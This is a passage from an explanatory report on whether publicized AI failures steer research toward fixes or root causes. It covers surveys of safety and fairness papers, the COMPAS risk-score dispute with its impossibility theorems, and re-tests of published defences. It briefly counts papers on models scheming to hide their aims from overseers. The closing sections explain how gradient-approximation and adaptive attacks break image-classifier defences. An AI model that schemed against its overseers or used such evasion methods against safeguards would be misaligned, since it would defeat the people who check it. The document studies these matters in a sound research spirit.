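The team could measure publicity by the number of news stories, and each bₖ would then give the response k months later. The month effect would control for the growth of the field. It would control for the effect of ChatGPT's release only if the release affected publicized and unpublicized faults equally, so the team should compare publicized chatbot faults with unpublicized ones.

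To find out whether publicity favours research on causes or on fixes, the team would estimate the model separately for root-cause papers and mitigation papers. People who did not know which faults had been in the news should sort the papers. A larger response among mitigation papers would mean that publicity shifts the balance towards fixes, even if root-cause research also grew. The follow-up must be long, because a study that stopped after a year would find mostly quick fixes.

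Journalists may choose to cover failures that researchers were about to study anyway. If papers on the publicized faults were already increasing faster than papers on the unpublicized ones before the news broke, the comparison would be unreliable. As with the newspaper strike, the team could look for times when coverage fell for reasons unrelated to a fault's importance. A fault that a company discloses during an election week may get little coverage because of the election, so the team could compare it with similar faults disclosed in quiet weeks.

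Publicity could also affect the controls. Suppose ten researchers leave an ignored fault to work on a famous one, and each writes one paper a year. The famous fault gains ten papers and the ignored one loses ten, so the comparison shows a difference of twenty even though total output has not changed. The team could detect this by recording what each author had worked on before.

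## What the papers do, classified by type of work

Nobody has yet sorted a large set of machine-learning papers into root-cause research and mitigation. But several teams have sorted papers by topic, method or contribution, and some of their categories are close enough to these two to be useful.

The largest of these classifications is in *Whose Safety?*, by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro. They mainly studied whether AI safety research addresses harm to Black people and concluded that it does not. None of the 2,182 safety papers they found names Black communities in its abstract. Their records of the topics and methods of thousands of papers over six years also show how the kind of work changed.

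### How Silva and Oduro sorted the papers

Silva and Oduro collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. About three quarters came from general machine-learning conferences, a fifth from language-processing conferences and 2.5% from conferences on ethics and society. The sample excludes journals, workshops, preprints, companies' own reports and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks.

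A language model first sorted the papers into four classes: AI safety, AI ethics, reliability and explanation, and general machine learning. Its instructions were to choose safety or ethics when in doubt, because a later stage could remove papers included by mistake but not recover those left out. This produced 3,172 safety candidates and 5,202 ethics candidates.

In the second stage, another version of the model read each candidate again, following instructions of about 4,100 words. It rated how central the concern was to the paper, from 1 for a side note to 3 for the main goal. Papers rated 1 were excluded, which left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. The model also gave each paper a main topic, such as interpretability or red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and recorded its methods and evidence.

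Silva and Oduro define safety narrowly, much as leading AI companies do in their safety policies. Their definition covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Jailbreaks fall under safety, and bias mostly falls under ethics. Adversarial examples that fool image classifiers belong to the reliability class, which the second stage did not cover. Most research on hallucination probably belongs there too, since that class includes truthfulness. The safety figures therefore apply directly to only one of the four failures, jailbreaks.

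To check the labels, Silva and Oduro had a language model from a different family relabel samples. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper was a candidate. They agreed 85% of the time on whether the concern was central enough, but 77% of candidates pass that step, so models guessing at that rate would also agree often. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was a mediocre 0.46 for this step and 0.83 for the broad topic groups. The division of safety papers among topics is therefore more reliable than their total number, although this check could not detect mistakes that both models made.

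### Did work on understanding lose out?

Safety papers increased from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The topics changed as well. Silva and Oduro report that interpretability and understanding fell from 55.9% of safety papers to 32.5%. Three other groups, which cover robustness and defence, capability control, and threat modelling, rose from 18% to 60% between them. Multiplying these shares by the yearly totals gives approximate numbers of papers, with each group's share of that year's safety papers in brackets:

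| Group of safety papers | 2020 | 2025 | Share of all accepted papers, 2020 | Share of all accepted papers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 19 (55.9%) | 417 (32.5%) | 0.27% | 2.1% |
| Robustness and defence, capability control, threat modelling | 6 (18%) | 769 (60%) | 0.09% | 3.8% |
| Agent foundations | 6 (17.6%) | 8 (0.6%) | 0.09% | 0.04% |

Silva and Oduro describe this as a shift from understanding models to attacking and constraining them. Fixes do not seem to have crowded out explanations, since the number of papers on understanding grew about 22-fold. Although the conferences nearly tripled in size, understanding's share of all accepted papers rose almost eightfold. It shrank only relative to the other three groups, which grew more than a hundredfold from almost nothing. Only agent foundations, the most theoretical group, stagnated, going from about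 six papers to about eight.

Understanding might have grown even faster if jailbreaks and defences had attracted fewer researchers. The counts can't rule that out, because they don't show what the people writing about defences would have done otherwise.

The 2020 starting point is also very unreliable. If the model had put five of the 19 papers on understanding into other groups, that year's share would have been 41%, not 55.9%. Silva and Oduro mark the shares as unstable for any year with fewer than 50 safety papers.

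Combining the years before 2025 gives a larger sample. Of the 779 papers on interpretability and understanding in the six-year totals, about 362 appeared before 2025. They made up 40% of the 900 safety papers from those years, compared with 32.5% in 2025. The combined share of the other three groups rose from about 49% to 60%. The shift therefore looks real. But 580 of the 900 earlier papers date from 2024, so this comparison mostly reflects the change from 2024 to 2025, and the size of any earlier decline depends on very few papers.

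A bigger problem with reading the trend as a change in researchers' priorities is that the study counts a defence for an image classifier as reliability research but a defence for a language model as safety research. In 2020 there was already a lot of research on adversarial examples, and much of it proposed defences for image classifiers, which the 18% excludes. When a researcher moved from defending image classifiers to defending chatbots, the same kind of work began to count as safety research. Some of the apparent turn towards mitigation must come from this difference in classification.

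ChatGPT was not yet available to jailbreak in 2020, so the small number of papers on attacks and safeguards that year doesn't show that researchers preferred explanations. Silva and Oduro link the later growth in such papers to the deployment of chatbots, but they did not test whether publicity had an effect.

In their figures, 422 papers over the six years dealt mainly with red-teaming and only 14 with scheming and deception, in which a model hides its aims from its overseers. This gap fits the idea that publicity influences what researchers study, since jailbreaks were in the news from early 2023 and researchers who followed the headlines would have ended up working on red-teaming. But convenience could explain most of the gap, because anyone with access to a chatbot can try to jailbreak it, whereas scheming is hard to produce and harder to recognize.

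### Interpretability is not the same as root-cause research

Even a perfect count of interpretability papers would be a poor measure of root-cause research. The study's safety class includes any interpretability paper that offers general insight into how models represent things or reason, even for toy models. A paper on how a small network adds two numbers would qualify, though it doesn't explain a failure. The group also includes 18 papers on monitoring, which can detect a failure without explaining it.

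Root-cause research can appear in the other groups too. A paper showing why refusal training leaves a model open to certain jailbreaks might count as red-teaming or as alignment training, depending on its emphasis. The threat-modelling group includes three papers on *model organisms*, which are models that researchers train to have a fault so that they can study how it arises. An explanation of adversarial examples like the one by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy would not count as safety research, because it concerns image classifiers.

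The other three groups also include work that isn't mitigation, since red-teaming finds failures and evaluations measure them. The clearest mitigation topics are alignment training, with 398 papers, and safeguards, with 124. Together they make up 24% of safety papers over the six years, or 30% with adversarial robustness included, while interpretability alone makes up 35%. Many red-teaming papers probably propose a defence as well, which would make the 24% and 30% too low. Still, treating the whole 60% in 2025 as mitigation considerably overstates mitigation's share.

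Silva and Oduro also found that 93.8% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, which are scores computed by a program, such as the percentage of attacks that succeed. Experiments on causes use these metrics too, as would the retraining test proposed earlier for the Google Photos error, so the high figure does not by itself show that the field neglects causes in favor of scores.

Papers could have several labels, and 93.8% of safety papers used automated metrics while 37.6% analysed what happens inside a model. These shares add up to 131.4%, so at least 31.4% of the papers did both. That is at least five in six of the papers that looked inside a model. The 93.8% figure is much better evidence about whether safety researchers study the people that AI systems affect, which is what Silva and Oduro wanted to know. Only about 1% of safety papers did, compared with about 10% of ethics papers.

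Only about 93 of the 4,226 ethics papers (2.2%) examine a model's internal workings, so few ethics researchers use the methods that safety researchers have developed for this. They may still be studying the causes of bias, because those causes may lie in the training data or in how an organization uses a system.

Classifying papers by field can also hide research on the side effects of fixes. Silva and Oduro mention papers on toxic-language filters, and one on alignment training, that found these measures harm some users, especially speakers of African American English. These papers study failures caused by mitigations, but they count as ethics research, so a tally of safety research leaves them out.

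### Broader definitions of safety

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used a wider definition of safety that includes robustness and interpretability in general. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety or 102 ethics keywords. In a test on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the safety keywords caught 91% of the safety papers but also flagged 41% of the others. They therefore had a language model read the 11,831 papers that passed and remove the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. Of these, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both.

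The two studies agree well about ethics but not about safety. Silva and Oduro found 1,882 of the other study's safety papers in their collection, but had classified only 27% of them as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. The reliability papers deal with robustness and related subjects, and much of the research on adversarial examples belongs in this category. Silva and Oduro say the general machine learning papers use safety terms in a different sense.

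We don't know whether the relative decline in work on understanding would still appear under the wider definition. Roytburg and Miller did not divide their safety papers into understanding and mitigation, because they were studying who works with whom. In their network of researchers with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. They suggest using interpretability techniques from safety research to audit systems for bias. The separation between the two groups may be one reason so few ethics papers look inside models, though interpretability methods may also suit some questions better than others.

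Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, came closer to classifying papers by type of work. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research up to November 2023, added papers by following citations, and sorted the 383 that qualified by method. The largest category was applied algorithms, meaning new techniques that researchers tested in experiments but often could not prove would work. Classifiers that tolerate mislabelled data are one example. Safer training for simulated agents was a separate category, and frameworks for analysing and testing systems were the third largest.

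Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find the causal mechanisms behind a model's decisions, was a smaller category. About 10% of the papers offered algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without experiments. In this collection, papers proposing new techniques outnumbered those offering explanations even before most of the recent growth in safety research. This is evidence against the view that safety researchers mainly sought understanding until chatbots arrived.

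However, the search favoured papers that propose techniques. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh looked for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". Engineers who propose a fix are likely to call it safe or robust, but someone who explains how a network reaches its decisions may use none of these words. The 383 papers therefore probably include too little research on how networks work, while the narrow definition in *Whose Safety?* leaves out many of the older fixes.

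### What fairness papers contribute

Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, examined 224 contributions to the main conference on fairness, accountability and transparency from 2018 to 2021. Two of the researchers read the papers in full and gave each one every label that applied. Of the papers, 69% dealt with fairness and 61% were technical. About 19% used quantitative empirical methods, such as randomized experiments, and 33% used qualitative ones, such as interviews.

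These labels don't separate causes from fixes, because an experiment can test why a system treats two groups differently or whether a correction works. The codebook comes closer to separating them, with distinct labels for developing algorithms, designing metrics and analysing problems mathematically, but a mathematical analysis may concern either a cause or a fix.

Only 23 of the papers used original data from the world, while 75 used ready-made datasets. The most popular was Adult Income, a set of American census records, followed by the COMPAS data. Researchers can compare ways of correcting bias using only a ready-made dataset. But to find out why a particular lender's or employer's system is unfair, they usually need to know how that organization built and used it, and ready-made datasets seldom contain this information. Fairness researchers' habit of using ready-made data therefore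 probably favoured mitigation, although some of that data, such as the COMPAS records, comes from a system in real use.

Some members of the field made a related complaint in a survey by Laufer and colleagues, who sent a questionnaire to 918 people connected with the conference and received 60 replies. On average, respondents rated work on new algorithms fairly highly for intellectual merit, but lower for its effect on society and its priority for the future. Several criticized the field for "solutionism", and one saw "a tendency to incrementally improve such technologies" without asking where they are appropriate. Sixty replies are too few to establish how common this view was. The criticism raises another possible response to a publicized failure, which is to stop using the system rather than do more research on causes.

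The more recent fairness collection doesn't separate work on root causes from work on patches either. Shrestha and colleagues sorted the papers by subject area, and the largest area, with 46% of the papers, combines general fairness research with bias mitigation. That area would include both a paper that explains how biased data leads to biased decisions and a paper that proposes a correction for them.

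Counts of papers by type are a poor measure of influence, because they give a widely cited study the same weight as a minor correction method. The median paper in the collection has 9 citations, while the most-cited has 5,913. That paper is a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. It traced the algorithm's bias against Black patients to the use of predicted medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients.

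### What papers on hallucinated code contribute

The only review that classifies hallucination papers by type of contribution covers a small part of the subject, language models that write faulty programs. Gao and colleagues report that 58% of the papers they reviewed propose new methods, 27% are empirical studies, 14% create benchmarks and 1% are surveys. These figures appear to be the clearest evidence that researchers prefer fixes.

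The percentages don't match the number of papers. The review's final selection contained 36 papers on code, so a single survey would be nearly 3% of them. Either the percentages describe a larger set or they contain a mistake. The selection rules also favoured papers about methods. Gao and colleagues accepted a paper only if it involved at least one method for a programming task or surveyed existing methods, so a purely theoretical paper on why models hallucinate might not have qualified.

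The "empirical studies" could be either root-cause research or simple measurements of how often models go wrong. In the wider literature on hallucination, Gao and colleagues describe a study in which Dziri and colleagues investigated whether chatbots' hallucinations come from the training data or from the models. More than 60% of the responses in the benchmark datasets already contained hallucinations, and models trained on them learned and amplified the errors. A classification like this one would label the study only as empirical, although it identified a cause and gave engineers an obvious remedy to try, cleaning the data.

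## A case history of the COMPAS dispute

Some researchers in the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, have said why they wrote their papers, which sorting papers by type can't show. A news investigation in May 2016 found that the score's mistakes fell unevenly on Black and white defendants. By October, several groups had shown mathematically that some unevenness was unavoidable. The journalists released their data, which later became one of the most popular test sets for methods of reducing bias.

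### Fairness research before 2016

Research on algorithmic fairness began before the investigation. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026), researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that the definitions could not all hold at once. Computer scientists took up the subject decades later. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) names a 2008 paper by Pedreschi and colleagues and a 2009 paper by Calders and colleagues as seminal. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork and colleagues, 2011) proposed that a system should treat similar people similarly. The first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) took place in 2014.

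A 2006 study had already found the same kind of racial disparity in another criminal risk score. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the study, in which Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army followed 532 men in a work-release programme. The score wrongly classified 42.7% of the African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7% of the white men. Sarah Desmarais, who had reviewed the American research on 19 such tools, told ProPublica that she could find no substantial body of studies on racial bias in them. In 2014 the US Attorney General, Eric Holder, asked the federal sentencing commission to study the question, but it did not.

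### The investigation and the company's reply

ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, then did the study itself. Its article *Machine Bias* opens with two arrests in Florida. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and Black, had joined a friend in taking a child's bicycle and scooter. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had shoplifted tools of about the same value and had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS gave Borden an 8 out of 10, which counts as high risk, and Prater a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, while Prater was in prison for another theft.

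Two cases prove very little, so the reporters used a public records request to get the scores of everyone whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They matched the scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and counted a person as having reoffended if police made a new arrest within two years. COMPAS draws on 137 questions, none of them about race. Treating scores of 5 and above as "higher risk" gave these counts:

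| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they later reoffended and found that the differences in error rates disadvantaged Black defendants in both groups. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants (the *false positive rate*). Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants as low risk, compared with 48% of white defendants (the *false negative rate*).

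Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, looked at how often defendants with a given rating reoffended. Among those rated higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants did. This share is the *positive predictive value*, and a score has *predictive parity* if the value is the same for both groups. COMPAS came close, and if anything a high score overstated the risk of white defendants slightly more. The company, later renamed equivant, said in its *Response to ProPublica* that it "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) confirmed that COMPAS also came close to a related standard, *calibration*, which requires that people with the same score reoffend equally often regardless of group.

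Neither side had made an arithmetical mistake. They had divided the same counts by different totals.

### Why both findings could be true

Chouldechova showed how the two sides' numbers depend on each other. Take a group of N people and write p for its *base rate*, the share who reoffend. FPR, FNR and PPV stand for the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the positive predictive value. The score correctly flags (1 − FNR) × p × N people as higher risk and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − p) × N. Since PPV is the share of flags that are correct, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Therefore:

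FPR × (1 − p) = (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR) × p

Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives her equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a risk score has the same positive predictive value in two groups with different base rates, it can't also have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in both. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and 500 reoffend in the first group and 300 in the second. In both groups, the score has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3. In the first group, it flags 350 of the 500 people who reoffend. For those 350 to make up 60% of all flags, it must also flag about 233 of the 500 who don't reoffend, which is a false positive rate of 0.47. In the second group, it flags 210 of the 300 who reoffend and 140 of the 700 who don't, which is a false positive rate of 0.20.

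An engineer could lower that group's false positive rate from 0.47 to 0.20 and keep the PPV at 0.6, but by the equation the FNR would then have to be 0.7. This would move the imbalance from false positives to false negatives, because the score would miss 70% of reoffenders in that group and 30% in the other.

The base rates in ProPublica's data were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones, so a score with predictive parity had to have different false positive rates for the two groups, different false negative rates, or both. The equation does not determine how large those differences must be. If COMPAS had missed 28% of the white reoffenders, as it did of the Black ones, and its PPV for white defendants had stayed at 59%, their false positive rate would have been about 32%. The gap between the groups would have been 13 percentage points instead of 21. Achieving this would take a score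 that better identified which white defendants would reoffend. Lowering the cut-off for white defendants would not be enough, because it would also lower the PPV. Part of the gap that ProPublica found was therefore due to this particular score and was not mathematically unavoidable.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a parallel result that does not depend on a cut-off between low and high scores. They treat the score as a probability and set three conditions. The score must be calibrated in each group, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 reoffend. People who reoffend must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people who don't. A score can meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal or it predicts perfectly who will reoffend.

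A short calculation shows why. Let y be the average score of people who reoffend and x the average score of people who don't. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = py + (1 − p)x, which rearranges to p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x. This gives 1 − y = x for a base rate of 0.5 and 0.3(1 − y) = 0.7x for a base rate of 0.3. If x and y are the same in both groups, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version: a score that nearly meets all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Their proof applies to any method of scoring, including a panel of human experts.

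Calibration and equal error rates are both desirable. Without calibration, a score of 7 would imply a different chance of reoffending for a Black defendant than for a white one, and a judge who knew this would have a reason to consider race alongside the score. With unequal error rates, Black defendants who would not have reoffended are wrongly rated high risk more often than white defendants who would not have. Berk, Heidari and colleagues, in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, count at least six kinds of fairness, some of them incompatible. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), used the Broward County data to show that fairness constraints can also conflict substantially with public safety.

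### What the publicity contributed

When Kleinberg heard about the dispute, he hoped to reduce the false positives while keeping the predictive value. "We thought, can we fix it?" he recalled in ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. He and his two colleagues downloaded the data, found that the fix was impossible, and worked out why. Their failed attempt at mitigation thus led to root-cause research. They posted their paper in September 2016, four months after the investigation, and Chouldechova posted hers in October.

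ProPublica reports that four groups, working separately, reached the same conclusion. ProPublica has an interest in crediting its own story, but the papers support its account. Chouldechova analysed ProPublica's data, and Kleinberg and colleagues give the investigation as the first of three motivating examples, before online advertising and medical tests. This is much more direct evidence that publicity affected research than any count of papers would be.

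But it is evidence about researchers who were already close to the subject. *Fairness Through Awareness*, which appeared five years before the investigation, thanks Kleinberg for helpful discussions. The publicity gave him a specific problem that he was already well prepared to work on. The theorem was also less new than it seemed in 2016, since researchers on educational testing had found similar conflicts forty years earlier. Matsui Smola and Smola nonetheless date the modern study of such results to the papers by Kleinberg and colleagues and by Chouldechova.

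Whiteacre's 2006 study found a similar gap, but no such wave of theory followed. ProPublica had a far larger audience, released its data, and drew a public reply from Northpointe. The reply probably mattered a great deal. An accusation of bias on its own prompts people to fix the score or stop using it. When a company can reply with true numbers that seem to contradict the accusation, it creates a puzzle that attracts mathematicians. We can't separate the effects of the press coverage, the data and the reply, since all three came within a few months.

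The theory did suggest a partial remedy. Chouldechova reinterpreted the COMPAS scores so that they were wrong equally often about Black and white defendants. The share of flagged defendants who reoffended then stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants. This made flags on Black defendants more reliable, but they no longer meant the same thing as flags on white defendants.

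Officials in Broward County told ProPublica that neither the investigation nor the research had changed how they used the scores. The Washington Post (2016) noted that the Wisconsin Supreme Court mentioned the controversy in a ruling that upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing. By contrast, the companies named in *Gender Shades* released better products within months. They could reduce the fault in their products without giving up anything they valued, whereas a court that wanted equal error rates would have had to give up predictive parity.

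### How the data became a benchmark

ProPublica published its data so others could check its analysis. Researchers soon also used the data to test new methods for making algorithms fairer. Fabris and colleagues examined 558 articles on fairness from 2014 to mid-2021 and found that 81 of them, about one in seven, used the COMPAS data. Only the Adult census data, from 1994, was used in more articles (118). More than 100 of the 226 datasets in the survey appeared in only one article.

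Adult's popularity shows that fairness researchers would have had a benchmark without ProPublica. But the COMPAS data was attractive because it came from a real system, recorded race, and had different base rates for different groups, which is what makes the problem hard. Once some influential papers had used it, later researchers needed it for comparison. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) acknowledges serious flaws in the data but uses it anyway, so that readers can compare the results with those of Kleinberg and colleagues. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) still used the data as a real-world case study, nine years after ProPublica released it.

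ProPublica's most popular file contained a substantial error that apparently nobody noticed for three years. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found it by plotting the dates when the county scored people. ProPublica's records ended on 1 April 2016, so it could follow people for two years only if the county had scored them by 1 April 2014. It correctly dropped people with later scores who had not reoffended, but kept 998 who had. This raised the file's overall recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

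The error left ProPublica's main finding intact, because a false positive rate is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and the file had the right number of them. The false negative rates barely changed either, because the 998 extra people had scores much like those of other reoffenders. Correcting the error weakened Northpointe's defence more. With the extra people removed, the positive predictive value falls from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white ones, so about half of the people with higher scores did not reoffend. Northpointe had analysed the same file without spotting the mistake. The theorems still apply, since the corrected base rates, 43% and 30%, are different.

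Correcting the file does not make it a good benchmark. In *It's COMPASlicated* (2021), Bao, Zhou and colleagues argue that data from risk-assessment tools contain too many measurement errors and biases to serve as benchmarks. An official may have recorded a defendant's race by looking instead of asking, for example. The outcome data are worse, because they record whom police arrested, not who committed a crime. A method that looks fair on these data may therefore be unfair to the people they describe. Desmarais, who co-wrote the paper, had told ProPublica in 2016 that the data on racial bias did not exist, before ProPublica produced the dataset that the paper criticizes.

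Researchers' own choices about the data introduced further problems. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined 69 publications that used the COMPAS data and found eight different ways of handling race among the 59 whose method could be determined. Thirty-eight of these 59 discarded some racial groups, 20 merged groups, and one kept the data as it was. Fifty-three reduced race to two categories, and only the one that used the full data kept Asian and Native American defendants as separate groups. A check of papers from 2023 found similar practices.

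Researchers can also use the data differently. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), a law journal article, used it to compare Hispanic defendants with others, in response to calls for independent audits of risk tools. ProPublica collected the data for a similar purpose. A researcher who only needs two groups and a score to improve has little reason to look at Hispanic defendants, or to plot the screening dates as Barenstein did.

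These choices can also change which method appears best. Simson and colleagues showed this with another popular dataset, on telephone marketing by a Portuguese bank. They prepared it in the seven ways that published papers had, and ranked 13 models each time. Rankings by predictive performance had an average correlation of 0.75 between versions, but for rankings by fairness the average was 0.04, so the fairest model in one version could be among the least fair in another. The unfairness may also be unstable. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) found that averaging many models trained on the COMPAS data left a gap in false positive rates of only 1.8% to 3%.

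### Did the mathematics narrow the question?

The theorems are arguably the best outcome a publicized failure could have. Two parties were accusing each other of bad statistics, and within months outsiders had explained why both sets of numbers came out as they did. The explanation also meant that nobody needed to keep looking for a score that would satisfy everyone.

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that computer scientists habitually define problems in ways that leave out the social setting, and that the resulting fixes can be ineffective or even dangerous. They describe five traps that follow from this habit. The *Framing Trap* is studying an algorithm apart from the people who act on its output. The *Formalism Trap* is treating a formula as the full meaning of a contested idea such as fairness. The *Portability Trap* is reusing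 a tool in a setting it does not suit. The *Ripple Effect Trap* is overlooking how a new tool changes the institution around it. The *Solutionism Trap* is assuming that the best answer must be technical.

*Machine Bias* also describes the case of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin. The lawyers on both sides had agreed on a year in the county jail, but the judge saw a high COMPAS score for violent crime and imposed two years in state prison. On appeal, Tim Brennan, who had helped create COMPAS, testified that he had not designed it for sentencing and had wanted to stay away from the courts. The judge reduced the term to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence without the score. Zilly complained that the score did not reflect the changes he was making in his life, such as his struggle to quit drugs. Equal error rates between Black and white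 defendants would not have addressed that complaint.

The theorems also take the base rates as given, and a root-cause inquiry could begin with them. Suppose that half the people in each of two groups reoffend, but that police arrest every reoffender in one group and only three in five in the other. The recorded base rates would be 0.5 and 0.3, as in the worked example above, and a score with the same PPV and FNR would again have false positive rates of 0.47 and 0.20. The equation would still hold, but the two groups would have reoffended at the same rate, and the gap in recorded rates would come from policing. The Broward County data contains only arrests, so it cannot show how much of the real gap in base rates arose this way.

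Still, it would be unfair to blame the theorists for the narrowing. Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and she also studies punishment. In her simplest model, a court gives a longer sentence to everyone with a high score. If the difference were two years, the false positive rates that ProPublica found would mean that, among people who would not have reoffended, Black defendants received sentences five months longer on average than white defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend one definition over another. Their result leaves courts and legislators with the political question of which mistakes they would rather make.

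The use of the COMPAS data as a benchmark did more to narrow the research. A paper that introduces a correction method, reduces race to two groups and reports a smaller gap on the data assumes that the choice of metric is settled and that arrests accurately measure reoffending. The habits that Simson and colleagues recorded suggest that many papers do this, although some of the 81 articles that Fabris and colleagues counted were theory or audits.

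Later theory has made it harder to defend such a paper as evidence of fairness. Matsui Smola and Smola treat a fairness criterion as a comparison of an average across two groups. They prove that if the groups' data differ at all, a model can satisfy every criterion on a finite list and still violate another, even when the base rates are equal. The theorem covers any difference in the data, however trivial, so some of the violations would not matter morally. A person therefore has to decide which differences matter. For such decisions, Selbst and colleagues recommend bringing the people and institutions around a system into its design.

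## Re-tests of published fixes

A paper that proposes a fix nearly always reports a test in which the fix worked. But the people who built the fix also chose the test, and another test might give a different result. A *re-test* is an independent evaluation of a published fix under harder or different conditions. Researchers have re-tested fixes for adversarial examples, bias and hallucination, and most of the fixes did worse than their inventors had reported.

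### Defences for image classifiers

By 2017, most of the many methods proposed for getting networks to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, so some researchers tried to detect and reject the altered images instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose any. Six of the ten performed much worse than their inventors believed, even against an attacker unaware of the detector. Against an attacker who knew exactly how it worked, five gave no protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

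One of these detectors was a digit classifier retrained with an eleventh category, "adversarial". It caught 98.5% of the altered digits made by an attacker unaware of it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained classifier directly, they succeeded every time, and the average change to the image was only 10% larger than before.

A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading conference, had just accepted. All nine supposedly resisted an attacker with full access to the network, and none came with a mathematical proof. Seven relied on *obfuscated gradients*, a form of the gradient masking described earlier, in which the defence's design leaves attackers without a useful gradient to follow. Some included a step with no usable derivative, some added randomness, and some ran chains of calculation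 so long that the gradient exploded or vanished.

Attackers can get around all of these. Suppose a defence first cleans up a picture x with a function g and then classifies the result with a network f, so that its output is f(g(x)). If g has no usable derivative, an attacker can't calculate how the output responds to a small change in x. But cleaning leaves a picture almost as it was, so g(x) ≈ x. The attacker can therefore run the whole defence as usual and pretend that g does nothing only when calculating the gradient:

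gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at the cleaned picture g(x)

The approximation is slightly wrong at every step, but over many steps it still leads to an adversarial example. Against a randomized defence, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. With methods like these, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Accuracy on altered images fell to between 0% and 9% for the six, not counting any adversarial training their inventors had combined with them. It fell to 55% for the seventh, which protected a classifier of handwritten digits.

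Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, one of which is that a one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps. They cautioned that the signs might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers began to treat the list as a sufficient test, although a defence can pass it and still have obfuscated gradients.

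*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that more inventors were testing their defences with *adaptive attacks*, which are designed to defeat a particular defence. The share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen of the recent defences they picked from top conferences to illustrate different strategies. Most of the thirteen gave no protection. The inventors acknowledged that the attacks worked in every case but one, where they did not reply.

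Many of the mistakes were mundane. One defence judged whether a picture was genuine partly by counting how many steps an attack would need to change its label. Both the defence and its test used custom attack code that left out a standard operation. A better attack reduced accuracy to 0% and was never detected.

Another defence used a separate detector for each category of image, and Tramèr and colleagues had expected it to survive re-testing. Its inventors had tested it with an attack that tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong categories at once, although a real attacker needs to fool only one. Attacking one detector at a time reduced accuracy from 30% to 11% for one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% for another.

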